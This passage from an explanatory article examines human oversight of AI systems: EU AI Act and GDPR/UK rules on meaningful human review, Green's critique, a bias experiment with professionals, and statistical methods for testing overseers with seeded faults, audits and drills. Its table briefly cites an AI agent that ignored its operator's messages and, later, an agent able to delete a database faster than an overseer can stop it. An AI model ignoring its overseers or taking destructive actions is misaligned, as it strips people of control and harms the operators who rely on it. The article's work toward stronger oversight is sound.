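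Article 26 covers overseers' skills, so Hallsworth is wrong to claim in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that the Act does not address them. He is largely right that it does not address whether overseers will have the attention or motivation for the job. Neither article sets the share of faults an overseer should catch or requires anyone to measure it.

### When the duties apply

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them by amending the Act a few days earlier. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Providers and deployers already have a more general duty to support the AI literacy of their staff.

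The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish detailed standards. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the law will presume that a company following the published standards meets the corresponding obligations. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, already has a guideline on Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*, but following it doesn't create the same presumption.

The standards could matter a great deal because the Act has few technical details. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg points out that providers mostly have to work out suitable measures themselves. She also raises the open question of how anyone can oversee highly autonomous agents.

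### When does a human decision count as human?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing them a loan. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Working Party of EU data protection regulators, treat this as a general ban. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

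In the guidelines' example, the ban doesn't apply if a bank employee decides on a loan with the help of an automatically generated profile, but it does if an algorithm decides and the bank sends out the answer without any meaningful human assessment. An employee who clicks "approve" on whatever the algorithm recommends is a harder case. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary of the regulators' draft, a token gesture isn't enough, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

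The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* changed the UK's version of Article 22, and the change took full effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically in most cases, as long as they tell people about the decisions and let them comment, contest the result and ask for human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

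The new UK law treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", but doesn't define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives a test in *Meaningful human involvement*. A person must have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In March, the ICO published a draft of its more detailed guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

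The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision is entirely automated only if the process gives nobody "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if a reviewer had the opportunity and never used it.

In the EU and the UK, adding a human reviewer can exempt an organisation from the rules on automated decisions, which gives it a reason to appoint one in name only. Organisations may also rely on such nominal review without realising it. According to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making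 Guidance* adds that many had described their tools as merely supporting human decisions.

### Can oversight rules do harm?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies can then make matters worse, because a government can justify using a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. That person may also get the blame when the algorithm fails. Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that their form of oversight works.

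One reply to Green is that oversight isn't supposed to make a bad system acceptable by itself. Article 14 describes it as particularly relevant to risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied, and Langer and colleagues call it the last layer of risk mitigation. That answers Green as far as the text of the law goes, but in practice people may still rely on oversight too heavily. An expert quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complains that too many people see oversight as a "panacea".

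Another reply is to specify when oversight can work. Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed conditions for this in 2024, and the Dagstuhl report lists four:

| Condition | What the overseer needs | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to change what happens | The Meta director whose agent ignored her messages |
| Epistemic access | Knowledge of what matters in the situation | Users who couldn't tell that a web domain key could delete a database |
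| Self-control | The ability to direct their own attention and actions | Arguably the Tempe operator watching television |
| Fitting intentions | A real aim of reducing the risk | A reviewer who only wants to clear the queue |

(The cases come from earlier sections, not from the seminar.) Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who meets these conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. This gives overseers some protection against the blame that worries Green, since it would be wrong to hold them responsible if they could not stop the system or had no way of knowing what it was doing.

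The conditions don't really refute Green, though, because they describe what an organisation would have to provide, and he doubts that most organisations provide it. The practical difference is that the AI Act requires a deployer to appoint someone qualified and support them, while Green's proposal would also require it to have evidence that such people catch the faults.

### Did professionals correct a biased AI?

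The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan.

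The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to return. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well or repaid more. About a third of the professionals worked alone, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told the professionals who were given its advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

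The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Neither had much influence on any single choice. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. But the advice still changed the overall pattern:

| Advice | Effect of gender on choices |
|---|---|
| None | Favoured women |
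| Fair AI | No clear preference |
| Generic AI | Favoured men |

The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This conclusion describes how often the professionals rejected the AI's advice, but they still adopted some of the AI's bias.

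The experiment is a fairly weak test of people whose job is to prevent discrimination. The researchers warned participants about the generic AI but paid them for picking applicants who performed well, and most would have earned more by always following whichever AI they had. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The result shows that giving people a warning and the final say isn't enough, but people with clear instructions and a reason to follow them might do better.

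Discrimination is also hard to see one case at a time, because choosing a man over a woman doesn't prove bias by itself. The bias becomes visible only across many choices. Langer and colleagues report that the seminar's group on hiring therefore separated reviewing individual matches from monitoring the system's overall results. Overseers who are assigned only to review individual matches are unlikely to notice a pattern.

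### Why a low override rate proves nothing

The easiest way to check overseers is to count how often they override the machine. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes advice from the ICO that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The second half of that test is essential, because good reviewers also agree with a good system nearly all the time. The override rate depends on three things:

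override rate = fault rate × share of faults caught + (1 − fault rate) × share of sound outputs wrongly overridden

Suppose three reviewers each check 1,000 outputs and override 20 of them:

| Per 1,000 outputs | Careful reviewer, good system | Inattentive reviewer, bad system | Reviewer overriding at random, good system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults present | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 | 20 |
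| Faults stopped | 20 | 20 | Probably none |
| Faults let through | 0 | 180 | About 20 |

All three have an override rate of 2%, so a manager who saw only that number couldn't tell the best reviewer from the other two. A high rate isn't reassuring either, because the Joint Research Centre's participants often rejected the fair AI's advice in favour of their own preferences.

### Testing with seeded faults

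A seeded fault is one that the organisation plants on purpose, so it knows the right answer. By seeding faults, the organisation can directly measure what share of faults an overseer catches, though a reliable measurement takes many seeded faults. Seeding may also keep people alert.

Suppose an overseer catches 3 of 20 seeded faults, or 15%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. If the overseer's true catch rate were 38%, they would still catch three or fewer about one time in 40. If it were 3%, they would catch three or more about one time in 40. More faults narrow the range:

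| Seeded faults caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 3% to 38% |
| 15 of 100 | 15% | 9% to 24% |
| 150 of 1,000 | 15% | 13% to 17% |

A test with 20 faults can show that an overseer is far below a required standard. An organisation that needs its overseers to catch 90% of faults can be confident that someone who catches three of 20 falls short. But a test this small can't reliably rank overseers. If one catches three and another catches eight, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time between two equally good people.

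Showing that someone is good takes longer. Suppose an overseer catches all 60 seeded faults. As with a run of clean checks, the highest plausible miss rate *m* is the one that would produce this result only one time in 20:

(1 − *m*)^60 = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 4.9%

The overseer's miss rate is therefore probably below about 5%. When no faults are missed, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of seeded faults, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 faults without a miss. An overseer who reviews 50 outputs a day, 2% of which contain a seeded fault, sees one seeded fault a day. At that rate, 60 faults take about three months and 300 take well over a year.

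A team can measure its catch rate sooner by pooling its reviewers' results. Twenty reviewers who each see one seeded fault a day produce 60 results in three days. But the pooled rate is an average, so a team that catches 90% of faults could consist of 18 reviewers who catch every fault and two who catch none.

The choice of faults matters at least as much as the number. In the experiment with silent defects, most people caught the mishandled refund but hardly anyone caught the scheduling error, so a company could get almost any score by choosing easy or hard faults. It would do better to draw the faults from real past failures and have someone other than the overseers' manager pick them. The calculation also treats each fault as a separate test, so the company learns much less from 60 versions of the same mistake than from 60 different ones.

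Planted faults tend to make people more suspicious, so overseers may do worse when the test is over. The organisation should record how many good outputs overseers reject, since someone who rejects everything will catch every planted fault. It also needs to make sure planted faults do no harm if people miss them, as Anthropic did in its trial.

### Audits and the clock

Seeded faults can test only for problems that somebody thought of. To find others, an organisation can have an expert review a random sample of past cases without seeing what the overseer decided. The rate at which the two agree has the same weakness as the override rate. If 2% of outputs are faulty, an overseer who approves everything will agree with a perfect auditor 98% of the time.

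Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For an overseer who approves everything, observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 98%, so kappa is zero. A simpler measure is the share of faults found by the auditor that the overseer had already caught. With 2% of outputs faulty, an audit of 500 would find about ten faults. If the overseer had caught five of them, the catch rate would be 50%, with a confidence interval from about 19% to 81%. This estimate may be too high, because an auditor with the same training as the overseer will probably miss some of the same faults.

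An audit should also count the correct outputs that the overseer made worse. Langer and colleagues suggest comparing the system's performance with and without oversight, which would reveal overseers who do more harm than good.

Time per decision is much easier to collect, and the logs that deployers must keep may already contain it. If a case takes two minutes to read and a reviewer approves it in four seconds, they didn't check it properly. But a longer time doesn't prove that a reviewer checked properly, since the students who followed a robot's marks on circuit boards searched for as long as those working alone and found fewer defects. If managers set a minimum time, people can also wait before they click.

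Time is more useful for checking the workload. If a proper review takes five minutes, one person can do at most 84 in seven hours. A company that assigns that person 200 a day knows, without testing anyone, that they can't review most of the cases properly. It would struggle to argue that it gives its overseers the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires.

None of these measures shows whether anyone acts in time. To find out, an organisation needs to record when an alert appeared, when a person read it, when they stopped the system, and when somebody confirmed the repair. Recording each time separately shows where the delay is. In the Medicare breach, most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the problem. The figures need to include alerts that are still open, because otherwise a team could improve its average by leaving difficult alerts unresolved.

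Serious alerts may be too rare to provide much data, so organisations can run drills on a copy of the system. A drill would also show whether the stop button works. If an agent can delete a database in nine seconds and the overseer takes four minutes to stop it, the overseer will be too late even if they notice the problem, so the company needs to restrict the agent's access instead.

Companies have a reason to avoid these tests. If a company found that its reviewers caught only 15% of seeded faults, a regulator or a rejected job applicant could use the written results as evidence that its oversight didn't work. The EU's standards could remove the advantage of not testing by requiring deployers to test their overseers. The tests would also provide some of the evidence Green wanted.
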